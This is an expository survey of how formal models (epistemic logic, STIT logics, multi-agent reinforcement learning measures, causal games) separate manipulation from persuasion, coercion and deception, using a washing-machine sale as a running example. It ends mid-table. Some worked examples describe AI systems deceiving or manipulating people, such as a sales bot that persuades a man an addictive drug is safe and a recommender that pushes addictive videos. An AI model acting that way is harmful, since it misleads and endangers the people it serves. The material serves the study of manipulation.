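# Telling manipulation apart from other social influence in formal models of agents

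## The problem and the concepts needed to state it

In a multi-agent system, several agents, human or artificial, act on a shared world and on one another. Logicians, economists and computer scientists build formal models of these systems, specifying what each agent can do, knows and wants precisely enough to prove what follows. Social influence, in the widest sense, is any effect of one agent's action on another agent's choices or mental states, intended or not, so it appears in nearly all of these models.

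Manipulation is narrower than social influence, and attempts to define it are fairly recent. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the first recorded English use of the word for the psychological control of people to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. When Leturc and Bonnet (2020) wrote *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (BIAT is short for "brings it about that"), they knew of no earlier work that modelled manipulation in a logic, although logics of social influence and of lying already existed. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) counts manipulation as one form of power among several, and thinks that separating it from persuasion, coercion and brute force is important but hard.

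### One sale, five versions

A man whose washing machine has broken down goes to a shop that stocks two models. One costs less to run, and the other breaks down less often. The saleswoman is the influencer, the agent whose action changes what another agent does or believes, and the customer is the target. In every version of this example, he buys the machine that costs less to run and pays the same price.

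- Case A, the declared interest. She tells him that she would like him to take this model because its maker pays her a commission. Then she shows him the running costs and repair records of both machines, complete and accurate. For the little washing he does, the saving outweighs the repairs. He checks the figures and buys.
- Case B, the favour. She offers no argument for the machine. She is one sale short of her monthly quota, tells him so, and asks him to buy this model to help her out. He does.
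- Case C, the threat. She knows that he sublets his flat in breach of his lease, and she will tell his landlord unless he buys this model. He buys it.
- Case D, the hidden commission. The maker pays her as in case A, but she keeps that to herself and poses as a neutral adviser. Everything she tells him is true. She dwells on the running costs and leaves out the repair records. He buys, convinced that he has had impartial advice.
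- Case E, the empty shelf. An hour earlier she sold the last of the rival machines to somebody else, with no thought of him. He finds one model left and takes it.

A record of who bought what cannot distinguish these cases. Adding the cause of the purchase hardly helps, because in all five something the saleswoman did contributed to it, and even case E is social influence in the wide sense. A search for lies misses case D, where every sentence is true. Cases A and D are hard to separate because she tells the truth in both, with the same commission and the same intention. The difference is how much the customer is in a position to know about her. The problem is to determine what a model must contain to distinguish all five cases.

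### Knowledge, belief and possible worlds

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, represents an agent's ignorance by the situations that the agent cannot rule out. Logicians call these situations possible worlds. For case D two of them will do:

- In world w, the saleswoman intends him to buy this model.
- In world v, she has no such intention and would as happily sell him the rival. She happens to say the same words, and he buys all the same.

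Leturc and Bonnet use a similar pair in their own example, a sale on an e-commerce site. In one world, the seller builds trust to bring about the purchase. In the other, the customer trusts the seller and buys without any deliberate influence.

Suppose that w is the actual world and the saleswoman knows this. The customer hears the same speech in either world and cannot tell which one he is in.

The general definition, as van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, set it out, needs a non-empty set of worlds, a list of the basic propositions true at each, and for every agent an accessibility relation. This relation links each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible when in it. Knowledge then has a simple truth condition:

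Kₐφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible to agent a from w.

Here i is the influencer, j is the target, q means "the customer buys this model" and c means "the saleswoman intends him to buy it". At w she considers only w possible, and c is true there, so she knows c (Kᵢc). He considers both w and v possible. Since q is true at both, he knows that he is buying (Kⱼq). But c is true at w and false at v, so he does not know whether she intends the purchase (¬Kⱼc and ¬Kⱼ¬c). In case A her declaration removes his link from w to v, so he knows c. The two cases can therefore have the same commission, intention and purchase, and differ only in that link.

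The operator B, for belief, has the same truth condition but uses a different accessibility relation. For knowledge, logicians usually require that every world be accessible from itself, so that an agent can know only what is true. For belief, they require only that some world be accessible from each world, which rules out contradictory beliefs but allows false ones. If the customer in case D trusts the saleswoman completely, v is the only world accessible from w under his belief relation. He then falsely believes that she has no stake in his choice (Bⱼ¬c).

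His ignorance can take stronger or weaker forms. Bⱼ¬c implies ¬Bⱼc, which in turn implies ¬Kⱼc, but neither converse holds. The choice of form matters when defining concealment, because a wary customer who suspects a commission but cannot confirm it satisfies ¬Kⱼc just as the trusting customer does, though one would hesitate to say that both are equally deceived.

These models idealise their agents, who, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, know every logically valid formula and draw the consequences of what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) adds that the standard approach fixes the basic propositions in advance and assumes that they exhaust what the agent can consider. The two-world model therefore cannot properly represent a customer who has never thought of a commission. It can only represent him as someone who has considered w and v and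 cannot decide between them.

### Beliefs about another agent's mind

The proposition c already concerns a mental state. A nested belief is a belief about another agent's beliefs, goals or intentions, and formulas express it by placing one operator inside another. We write Iᵢq for "i intends that q" and leave "intends" undefined for now. Then "the customer does not know that the saleswoman intends the purchase" becomes ¬KⱼIᵢq.

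An example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues shows why the order and number of the operators matter. Ann e-mails Bob the date of a dinner, and Bob reads the message. Bob now knows the date, and he knows that Ann knows it. Ann does not know that Bob knows it, because she cannot tell whether he has opened the message. If he replies, she learns that he knows, but he cannot be sure that she has read his reply. A telephone call would make the date common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The face-to-face declaration in case A also creates common knowledge.

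Hiding an intention on purpose requires knowing that the other person is unaware of it. In case D the saleswoman knows that the customer does not know of her intention, which is written Kᵢ¬KⱼIᵢq. This formula is true at w, because w is the only world she considers possible and he does not know of her intention there. A saleswoman who assumes that everybody knows how shops pay their staff may have a customer who is just as ignorant, but she does not know that he is and has concealed nothing. Even Kᵢ¬KⱼIᵢq is not sufficient for concealment, because an agent can know that someone is ignorant without keeping him ignorant. To express that she keeps him ignorant, a model must also represent what an agent deliberately brings about.

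It also needs worlds that differ only in what somebody knows. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is running late for a job interview. He leaves a message asking a friend, Carol, to warn Alice, but he doesn't know whether the warning reached her. He must therefore consider two worlds possible, one in which he is late and Alice knows it, and one in which he is equally late and she doesn't. The saleswoman has the same kind of doubt when she wonders whether her customer has seen through her, and no list of prices, commissions and purchases can represent it.

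### That, what and how

The formula ¬KⱼIᵢq covers only one of the things a target may not know. He may not notice that anyone is influencing him. He may notice but be mistaken about what the influencer wants. Or he may know both and still not see how the influence works on him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has material for each. A subliminal advertisement, if such advertisements worked as popular accounts claim, would escape the target's notice altogether. Othello knows that Iago is advising him but not that Iago means to destroy him. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate. Such a patient can know that the surgeon is steering him, and towards which choice, without knowing that the way the figure is presented is part of what is influencing him.

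These are easy to confuse. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It then contrasts covertness with persuasion, where the persuaded party generally knows of the attempt. If the surgeon's patient knows of the attempt but not the method, the influence is covert under the definition, but the contrast groups it with persuasion.

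Applied to the sale, the distinctions come out as follows.

| Case | Does she intend the purchase? | Does he know that she is influencing him? | Does he know what she wants? | Does he know how the influence works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, declared interest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, favour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C, threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D, hidden commission | Yes | Yes, as advice | No | No |
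| E, empty shelf | No | Perhaps not | She wants nothing from him | He sees only that the rival is gone |

Intention and awareness together pick out cases D and E, but they do not distinguish A, B and C from one another, so a model with only these two concepts cannot tell an argument from a threat. To do that, it must also represent how her action leads to his choice. In case A he buys because of what he has learned about the machines. In case B he buys because she wants the sale and he takes on her goal. In case C he buys because she has made refusing worse for him.

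### Working senses of the terms

Influence is the broadest of the terms. In Cohen's view, one can read it as covering all human communication and much causal interaction as well. Persuasion, in the sense most useful for comparing models, is influence that changes the target's beliefs or preferences through what the influencer communicates. Case A is a clear example.

Authors define "persuasion" differently, and these differences can look like disagreements about manipulation. Leturc and Bonnet define it as one agent deliberately making another believe something. Taken literally, this covers part of case C, since the saleswoman has to make the customer believe that she will ring his landlord. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses the word for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour and treats manipulation as a subset. Philosophers who contrast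 manipulation with persuasion mostly mean rational persuasion. The 2026 paper also distinguishes rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. Case D is persuasion in the broad sense but not rational persuasion.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Leturc and Bonnet add that the pressure is open, as when a robber with a gun makes sure that the victim knows he is under threat. Case C fits both descriptions, since it involves a threat that would be useless if the customer did not hear of it.

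Deception usually means getting someone to hold a false belief, which does not require a false statement. In case D, the saleswoman intends the customer to believe that his adviser is impartial, and he does. Leturc and Bonnet use a slightly different definition, in which the deceiver makes the target believe something while hiding related matters. They expressly include half-truths and omissions, such as the saleswoman's silence about the repair records.

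That leaves manipulation, whose definition is disputed. Cohen regards it as more or less uncontroversial that manipulators aim to influence people's beliefs, choices, emotions and the like in a direction the manipulators want, but finds it hard to say which of these influences count as manipulation. A common answer is that manipulation is any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Case B suggests that this definition is too broad. The saleswoman who asks for a favour threatens nobody and gives no evidence about the machine, yet it would be odd to accuse her of manipulating her customer.

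Carroll and colleagues sort the possible definitions of manipulation by four features: whether the influencer has an incentive, whether it has an intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Case D has the first three. Harm is less clear, because the customer ends up with the same machine that the full figures in case A favored. If case D is still manipulation, the most likely reason is the concealment. Leturc and Bonnet include concealment in their definition: the manipulator deliberately uses another agent for its own end while making sure to hide that use. Philosophers dispute whether hiding is essential, since people also call it manipulation when the pressure is in plain view.

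## Models that represent only the target's options and its beliefs about the world

*A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014; longer journal version, 2016) defines what it is for one agent to influence another agent's choice. This is a more basic problem than manipulation, which Leturc and Bonnet formalised six years after the 2014 paper. The paper uses STIT (short for "sees to it that"), a family of logics that describes an action by what the agent's choice guarantees. On its definition, i influences j to perform a voluntary action if and only if i sees to it that every rational choice of j will lead j to perform it. The definition does not refer to what i wants or to what j thinks about i.

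Their examples of influence include requests, orders, advice, promised rewards and threatened sanctions, as well as using up a resource and so getting in somebody's way, intentionally or not. All five versions of the washing-machine sale could therefore count as influence.

### Choices as sets of histories

A history in a STIT model is one complete course of events. A moment is a point that several histories share because the future is still open. An agent's choices at a moment partition the histories that pass through it, which means that each of those histories belongs to exactly one choice.

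Suppose four histories, h₁ to h₄, run through the moment when the saleswoman greets her customer. If she recommends the machine that costs less to run, the future will be h₁ or h₂. If she keeps quiet, it will be h₃ or h₄. She can rule out h₃ and h₄ by speaking, but she cannot choose between h₁ and h₂, because which one occurs depends on what the customer does afterwards.

A world in these models is one moment on one history. The worlds w and v of the epistemic model stood for what the customer could not rule out. STIT worlds stand for courses of events that somebody's choice can still bring about or prevent. The basic operator has this truth condition:

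[i stit]φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world that belongs to the same choice of i as w.

In other words, i's choice guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. Logicians call this the Chellas operator, after the man who proposed it, and it has an awkward consequence. Every agent sees to it that two and two make four, since that holds on every history. The deliberative operator removes the problem by adding a negative condition. With □φ for "φ is true on every history through the present moment" and ◇φ for "φ is true on at least one of them", it is:

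[i dstit]φ = [i stit]φ ∧ ¬□φ

An agent i deliberatively sees to it that φ when her choice guarantees φ and φ might otherwise have been false. Despite its name, the operator does not represent deliberation, purpose or knowledge. If leaning on a door is one of her choices, and leaning shuts it, then by leaning she deliberatively sees to it that the door is shut, even if she never notices.

### Why nobody can guarantee another agent's deliberate act

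The obvious way to write "i influences j to do φ" is [i stit]X[j dstit]φ, where X stands for "at the next moment". This means that i sees to it that j will deliberatively see to it that φ. Lorini and Sartor prove by contradiction that no formula of this form can be true in any STIT model.

1. Unpacking the deliberative operator turns the assumption into [i stit]X([j stit]φ ∧ ◇¬φ). After i's choice, j guarantees φ, and some history on which φ fails is still open.
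2. Whatever one agent guarantees alone, all the agents guarantee together. With Agt for the group of all agents, [Agt stit]X([j stit]φ ∧ ◇¬φ).
3. STIT assumes that there is no choice between undivided histories: if two histories still run together at the next moment, nobody can already choose between them now. The agents' combined choice therefore leaves open every history through the next moment, and what it guarantees must hold on all of them: X□([j stit]φ ∧ ◇¬φ).
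4. Whatever j sees to is true, so X□(φ ∧ ◇¬φ).
5. If a conjunction holds on every history, so does each half of it: X(□φ ∧ □◇¬φ). Since what holds on every history holds on the actual one, this gives X(□φ ∧ ◇¬φ).
6. At the next moment φ would then be true on every history and false on at least one, which is impossible.

In the shop, if the saleswoman's talk strictly guaranteed the purchase, the customer would buy in every history that remained after it. He would have no choice left to make, and he could not deliberatively see to the purchase.

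The result depends on the negative condition. Older logics of "bringing it about" allow one agent to bring it about that another brings something about. In STIT this is a contradiction, which Lorini and Sartor regard as a point in STIT's favour, because an action brings about an outcome only if the outcome might not have happened without it. But people do get others to act, so a definition of influence has to leave the target an alternative and still let the influencer determine what the target does.

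### Influence through the target's preferences

To solve this problem, Lorini and Sartor draw on the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that an act can be free even if something causes it. In his view, a person could have acted differently if they would have done so had they chosen to. An influencer can then leave the target's options open while shaping which one the target prefers.

To express this, the model marks some of each agent's choices as rational, meaning only that they agree with that agent's own preferences. Every agent has at least one rational choice at every moment. The operator [j rstit]φ is true when the following conditional holds: if j's current choice is a rational one, then it guarantees φ. A deliberative version, [j rdstit]φ, is true when j's current choice, if rational, deliberatively sees to it that φ. Influence is then:

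[i infl j]φ = [i stit]X[j rdstit]φ

The contradiction no longer follows, because the customer may still make an irrational choice. On a history where he does, the "if" part of the conditional is false, so the conditional is true whatever he buys. The saleswoman can therefore guarantee the conditional on every history without guaranteeing the purchase.

Lorini and Sartor illustrate the definition with an example in which an apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table. Agent 1 chooses one and eats it, and then agent 2 chooses from the other two. Agent 2 likes apples better than bananas and bananas better than pears. Agent 1 eats the apple. Agent 2 can then eat the banana or the pear, but only the banana is a rational choice. Both conditions of the definition hold, because every rational choice of agent 2 leads to the banana and the pear remains available. So agent 1 influences agent 2 to eat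 the banana.

This makes agent 1's choice sufficient for what agent 2 does. Lorini and Sartor also want a stronger notion, on which agent 2 would have done something else had agent 1 chosen differently. They define it as:

[i sinfl j]φ = [i infl j]φ ∧ ¬□X[j rstit]φ

The added part excludes results that a rational j would bring about whatever happened now. The fruit example passes, since agent 2 would have taken the apple if agent 1 had eaten the banana or the pear. But the formula is weaker than the description, because a single alternative history is enough to satisfy it. Suppose that agent 2 likes bananas best and will eat the banana if it is available. Agent 1 eats the apple, and agent 2 eats the banana. Under the formula, agent 1 has strongly influenced her to eat the banana by leaving it on the table, because he could have eaten it himself and then she would not have.

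Both operators can be chained. For example, the maker of the washing machine may offer the saleswoman a commission to influence her to influence the customer to buy. Lorini and Sartor show that this amounts to the maker influencing her to ensure that the customer will buy if he then chooses rationally.

The fruit example leaves out agent 1's goals and agent 2's thoughts about him, which matter more for manipulation. Because the example gives agent 1 no goal, the formula is true whether he ate the apple because he was hungry, because he mistook it for a plum, or to steer agent 2 towards the banana and keep the pear for later. The general model does mark the choices that agent 1 prefers, but the definition never refers to them, and preferring to eat an apple is different from having a goal about what someone else should eat. The model doesn't represent agent 2's thoughts about agent 1 either;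 she sees two pieces of fruit and takes the one she likes better.

### Where the preferences come from

The 2014 logic takes as given which choices are rational, and Lorini and Sartor concede that it does not describe how rational choices depend on preferences over outcomes. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin (2022) make the same criticism of the journal version in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of ‘Seeing-to-it-that’*. That version uses only a propositional variable to express that j is rational, and does not connect the variable to what j can choose.

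In Herzig and colleagues' own logic, a state records which facts are true, which facts each agent controls and which facts each agent is attempting to change. A fact changes at the next step when an agent who controls it attempts to change it. In their example, two people share a room. One controls the heating. The other controls the window and wants to save energy, so she prefers the window closed whenever the heating is on. The first person switches the heating on. If the second is rational, she closes the window, and they verify step by step that the influence formula is true.

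This language can describe an agent who is trying to change what another agent is trying to do, as in one variant of the example, where the first person orders the second to see to the window. But the definition of influence does not use this aim. In the starting state of the influence example, the first person is trying only to warm the room, and he still influences the second.

### The sale as a STIT model

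The influence operator looks one step ahead, so in case E the step must be long enough to cover the hour between the sale of the last rival machine and the customer's arrival. Given a step that long, what she does in each of the five cases leaves buying this model as his only rational choice. He always has an alternative, because he could leave without a machine. So [i infl j]q, where q is "the customer buys this model", is true in all five cases.

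The stronger version is also met, because it requires only one history in which he would not rationally have bought the machine, and the saleswoman could always have sold this machine to somebody else before he reached it.

The tree of histories contains more information than the operator uses. In case E, no history has the customer buying the rival machine, because the shop has none left. In case C, the histories in which he refuses are also those in which his landlord hears about the sublet flat. A modeller can therefore pick out these two cases by the customer's options and their outcomes. But these don't show that E is an accident, because they would be the same if the saleswoman had carried the rival machine into the stockroom to force his choice.

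Cases A and D expose a different gap. Lorini and Sartor name two ways to influence a choice: adding or removing options, and changing the options' payoffs, as a threat does. The honest saleswoman changes what her customer knows about the two machines, but not which machines he can choose or what each will cost him. The model can represent this only as a change in which choice is rational, without recording the reason.

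### Adding beliefs: John, the bot and Ann

*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, including Lorini and Sartor, 2021) keeps the STIT operators and adds named actions, knowledge, belief and a simple form of desire. It distinguishes influence by removing or adding options, called regimentation, from influence by changing the target's beliefs, called persuasion.

Their running example contains both. John has back pain and visits websites that offer medical advice and sell drugs. A bot promises him a fairly priced remedy that will end all pain and cause no dependency. The bot knows the drug is addictive and has serious health consequences. John believes the promise, buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so he stops.

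The model labels each history as plausible or implausible to each agent, and as good, bad or neutral for that agent, depending on whether the agent gets what it likes and avoids what it dislikes. An agent believes φ when φ is true at every world that is consistent with its knowledge and that it finds plausible. An agent's beliefs and desires determine which actions are rational for it. An optimistic agent picks an available action whose best outcome, according to its beliefs, is at least as good as that of any other available action. A pessimistic agent does the same with the worst outcomes.

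One more ingredient is knowledge after deciding, written Kᵢ* here. It is what agent i knows given the action it has chosen, though it may still be unsure what the others will do. The main definitions are then short:

Influences(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ*[i dstit]X[j rstit]φ

Persuades(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ*[i dstit]XBⱼφ

Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ BᵢX¬φ

i influences j when i knowingly and deliberatively sees to it that j, if rational, will see to it that φ. This definition has two versions, one for each kind of rationality. i persuades j when i knowingly sees to it that j believes φ, which includes maintaining a belief that j already holds. i deceives j when i persuades j of φ while believing that φ will be false.

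Bonnet and colleagues divide deception by its expected effect on the target. Deception is malevolent if the deceiver believes holding the false belief will be bad for the target, benevolent if the deceiver believes it will be good, and reckless if the deceiver does not know either way. Smooth-talking is persuasion by someone who doesn't know whether φ is true.

The example assumes the bot knows that its suggestion will make John believe that only the pill will end his pain and that he won't become addicted. The bot also knows that John regards a life without pain or addiction as good, that he has the pill and could choose not to take it, and that he will choose as an optimist. John then believes that taking the pill is his only good option, and an optimist takes it. Since he could have done otherwise and the bot knew all this, it follows that the bot influences John to take the pill. If the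 bot also knows that the pill causes addiction and that addiction is bad for John, the persuasion is malevolent deception.

Ann's part shows how the definition of influence has changed since 2014. Once she has hidden the pills, John can only go without them. The 2021 definition counts this as influence because it uses the plain operator for the target, not the deliberative one. The 2014 definition would not, because it requires that the target still have an alternative. The 2021 definition therefore includes knowingly making something impossible for someone.

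### What John has to believe about the bot

None of these definitions requires the target to believe anything about the influencer's goal. In the definition of influence, the target's mind matters only through his rationality, which depends on what he expects from each of his own actions. Persuasion and deception require him to believe φ, which can be any proposition. The extra clauses for malevolent, benevolent and reckless deception concern what the deceiver believes or knows about the effect on the target. In the worked example, all John knows about the bot is that it is making the suggestion, and this is a premise of the example rather than part of any definition.

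John's opinion of the bot would surely affect whether he believes the promise. A patient who thinks a website is meant to sell him pills has a reason to discount its claims, unlike one who thinks they come from a disinterested doctor. The model skips this step by assuming that the suggestion will produce the belief. If John knew the bot's purpose and believed the promise anyway, the model's premises would still hold, and so would its conclusions.

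Ann's intervention shows the same limitation. She might tell John what she is doing and why, or empty the closet while he is asleep and let him think he has run out. In both cases he has no pills and she knows it, so the model treats her influence as the same.

Case D, the hidden commission, is harder to judge because the result depends on which belief φ stands for. Bonnet and colleagues say that they do not explicitly model deception by telling the truth, which counts in their logic as persuasion. If φ is "this machine suits me", the saleswoman persuades the customer of something she believes herself, as in case A. But their formula is about the belief she produces, not what she says to produce it, and φ could also be "she earns no commission on this machine". By posing as a neutral adviser, she knowingly sees to it that he believes this, and she knows it is false. The formula then classifies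 case D as deception, and as benevolent deception if she thinks the belief will do him good.

The logic can therefore distinguish A from D if the modeller includes the commission. But it would still classify the sale as ordinary persuasion if the customer were a little warier. Suppose he wonders whether she has a stake in the sale, cannot tell, and buys because the running costs impress him. She has hidden her commission from him just as deliberately, but he holds no false belief about her, so she has not deceived him about it. The language can express that she knowingly sees to it that he does not know of the commission (Kᵢ*[i dstit]X¬Kⱼcom, with com for "she earns a commission"), but no definition in the 2021 logic uses such a formula.

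In case B, she persuades him that she is one sale short of her quota. Actions in this logic never change how good a history is for anyone, so her request cannot give him a new desire, and the modeler has to assume that he already wanted to help people in her position. Case B then differs from case A only in what she persuades him of. In case C, she persuades him that refusing will leave him much worse off, which is true, so this too is persuasion without deception. In case E, she does not influence him in the 2021 sense, because she did not know that he would come in when she sold the last rival machine.

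### Influence as a shift in behaviour

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several artificial agents learn by trial and error from rewards, measured influence to help agents learn to coordinate. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing one another. At each time step, an agent simulates other actions it could have taken and computes how they would have changed what the other agents do. Its reward grows with the change its actual action makes. Jaques and colleagues show that this is equivalent to rewarding agents for high mutual information between their actions, which is how much one agent's action reveals about another's.

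A policy, in this field, gives the probability of each action an agent might take. Influence is the distance between two policies of the target: the one it follows given the influencer's actual action, and the one it would follow on average over what the influencer might have done. A usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all the target's actions, where p is an action's probability under the first policy and q its probability under the second. If the customer buys with probability 0.9 after the saleswoman's talk and with probability 0.5 on average, her influence is

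0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A threat, favour, honest argument or hidden commission that moves him from 0.5 to 0.9 also scores 0.53 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the reward ignores whether the effect benefits the agent or those it affects. The agents in that paper instead seek control over their own future states and treat one another as interference.

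Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined how influence is measured. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the interactions that matter in a crowd by comparing an agent's policy with the policy it would have if one neighbour's action replaced the average action of all its neighbours. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an agent's influence as how much its action increases certainty about the other agents' decisions. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) measures influence between language models that take turns reasoning together, and estimates how much each step affects the next by averaging over steps with similar content.

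*PIMAEX* (2025) separates policy influence, the shift in what the target does, from value influence, the shift in how much future reward the target expects. In the sale, value influence can separate a threat from an argument, which policy influence cannot, because the threat in case C lowers the customer's expected reward while the figures in case A raise it. But value influence also groups some dissimilar cases together. It groups the empty shelf in case E with the threat if the customer would have preferred the rival machine, since the shelf then lowers his expected reward too, and it groups the hidden commission in case D with the honest advice, since both raise it.

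Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose the most elaborate of these measures in *MAGIC*. They argue that earlier measures mostly capture immediate responses and that strong influence is not always useful. For example, an agent chasing prey can move aside in a way that helps a teammate only several steps later, but it can also disrupt the teammate's route and spoil the hunt. Their method replaces one agent's action in a given situation with several alternatives, keeping the other agents' current actions fixed. A learned model predicts how each version would unfold. The effect score is the average distance between the teammates' predicted futures after the actual action and after the alternatives, with a weight for each future step.

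Before adding that score to the reward, Yu and colleagues multiply it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage, or how much better the whole team is doing than expected. Agents therefore earn a reward for affecting teammates mainly when the team is doing well. In tests, the method improved final performance over leading earlier methods by an average of 26.9% on simple particle worlds and 10.1% on StarCraft combat tasks.

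Looking several steps ahead changes the result for case E. The customer is not in the shop when the saleswoman sells the last rival machine, so a measure that covers only the next few seconds assigns her no influence on him. A measure with a long enough horizon detects the effect. The gate adds a judgement about results, but a gate computed from the purchase alone would treat all five cases alike, because the customer leaves with the same machine at the same price in each.

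### Which cases come out alike

The table assumes that each of her actions raises the probability of the purchase by the same amount and that every time horizon is long enough to include case E.

| Definition or measure | Cases that satisfy it | Cases it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, Lorini and Sartor | A, B, C, D, E | All five |
| Strong influence, Lorini and Sartor | A, B, C, D, E | All five |
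| Influence, Bonnet and colleagues | A, B, C, D | A, B, C and D |
| Persuasion about whatever makes him buy, Bonnet and colleagues | A, B, C, D | A, B, C and D |
| Deception about the commission, Bonnet and colleagues | D | A, B, C and E |
| Shift in policy, Jaques and colleagues | A, B, C, D, E | All five |
| Value influence, *PIMAEX* | Depends on what he expects | A and D; C and E in direction |
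| Gated multi-step effect, Yu and colleagues | A, B, C, D, E | All five |

Deception about the commission is the only entry that isolates case D, and it does so because the modeler wrote the relevant fact into the model by hand. The 2021 language offers a more general substitute because it labels histories as good or bad for each agent. It can therefore express that the customer believes his purchase would be good for the saleswoman. One could try to define a hidden interest as a benefit to her that he does not know about.

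The proposed definition doesn't distinguish between what benefits her and what she is trying to achieve. Suppose she also earns the commission in case E. His purchase then benefits her as much as it does in case D, and he knows just as little about that benefit. The definition therefore gives her a hidden interest in both sales, although in case E she was not trying to get him to buy anything. To exclude that case, a model has to represent what she intends him to do, which can't be inferred from a label for what would be good for her.

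## What it means for the influencer to intend the target's response

One way to tell whether the saleswoman is trying to get the customer to buy is to ask what she would have done if the customer had been certain to buy anyway. She would have had no reason to give one-sided advice in case D, but she would still have sold the last rival machine to the earlier customer in case E.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base their definition of intention on this test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The definition requires a model in which one can hold an outcome fixed and work out what the agent would then choose.

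### Causal models of games

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, introduce structural causal games, which combine game theory with causal modelling. Arrows connect variables that directly affect one another, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. There are three kinds of variable:

- Chance variables are facts that no player decides, such as whether the customer minds repairs.
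- Decision variables are the players' choices, such as what the saleswoman says and what the customer buys.
- Utility variables are numbers that belong to a particular player, who tries to make their expected sum as high as possible.

An arrow into a decision variable means that the player observes the variable it comes from before deciding. In case D, no arrow runs from the commission to the customer's choice. A player's policy specifies a choice for each possible set of observations. Background variables represent chance, and a setting assigns a value to each of them. A setting and everyone's policies together determine the value of every variable.

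These games extend an older model, the multi-agent influence diagram, which has the same three kinds of variable but only probabilistic links between them. Hammond and colleagues give the links a causal meaning, so a modeller can intervene, for example by making the purchase happen whatever the saleswoman says, and calculate the consequences.

Ward and colleagues use a version with a single decision, so the target's response is a chance variable that depends on what the influencer does. The graph represents the world as the influencer believes it to be.

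### Guaranteeing the outcome anyway

In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. If only the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect.

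Agents often have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore lets an agent intend a set of outcomes, but the set must be minimal. Otherwise it could also include the charity newsletter she now receives, which was not one of her reasons for giving.

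The last refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a recommendation algorithm shows a user addictive videos to increase viewing time, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm intends the viewing when its choice of video produces it, but not when the user is asleep, because the app would then have kept running whatever it had recommended. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gives the opposite result, because it requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy, and the best outcome for this algorithm is that the user falls asleep.

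Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative it could have followed, Y a set of outcomes and W a set of settings. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes in Y, in the settings in W, if

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y held fixed in W]

and no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality. "Held fixed" means that the outcomes take the values they would have had under π.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes in its own model of the world. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't cause it intentionally, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

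### The sale with numbers

Suppose the saleswoman earns 10 if the customer buys this model and 2 if he buys the rival. In case D, she thinks he is equally likely to mind repairs or not, and she expects one-sided advice to sell him this model either way, earning her 10. If she recommended the rival, he would buy it and she would earn 2. If he were guaranteed to buy this model whatever she recommended, recommending the rival would also earn her 10. It would then be just as good for her as giving one-sided advice, so she intends the purchase.

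The result changes if the alternative is to show him the complete figures. She expects him to buy this machine after seeing them only if he doesn't mind repairs, so this policy is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. Guaranteeing the purchase in the setting where he does mind repairs is enough to raise that to 10. If he doesn't mind them, he would have bought the machine anyway, and the definition does not count that purchase as intended. The customer in this example doesn't mind repairs, since he also chose this machine after seeing the full figures in case A, so under this alternative she did not intend his purchase. Whether she intended it therefore depends on which alternative policies the modeller includes.

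In case E as first described, the saleswoman does not think about the customer at all, so she cannot intend his purchase. The case is harder if she expects him, knows that he prefers the rival machine and looks forward to the commission. The table compares this version with case D and with one in which she hides the rival machine in the stockroom.

| What she does | Worth to her | Alternative | Worth of the alternative | The same, with his purchase guaranteed | Does she intend his purchase? |
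|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one-sided advice (D) | 10 | Recommend the rival | 2 | 10 | Yes |
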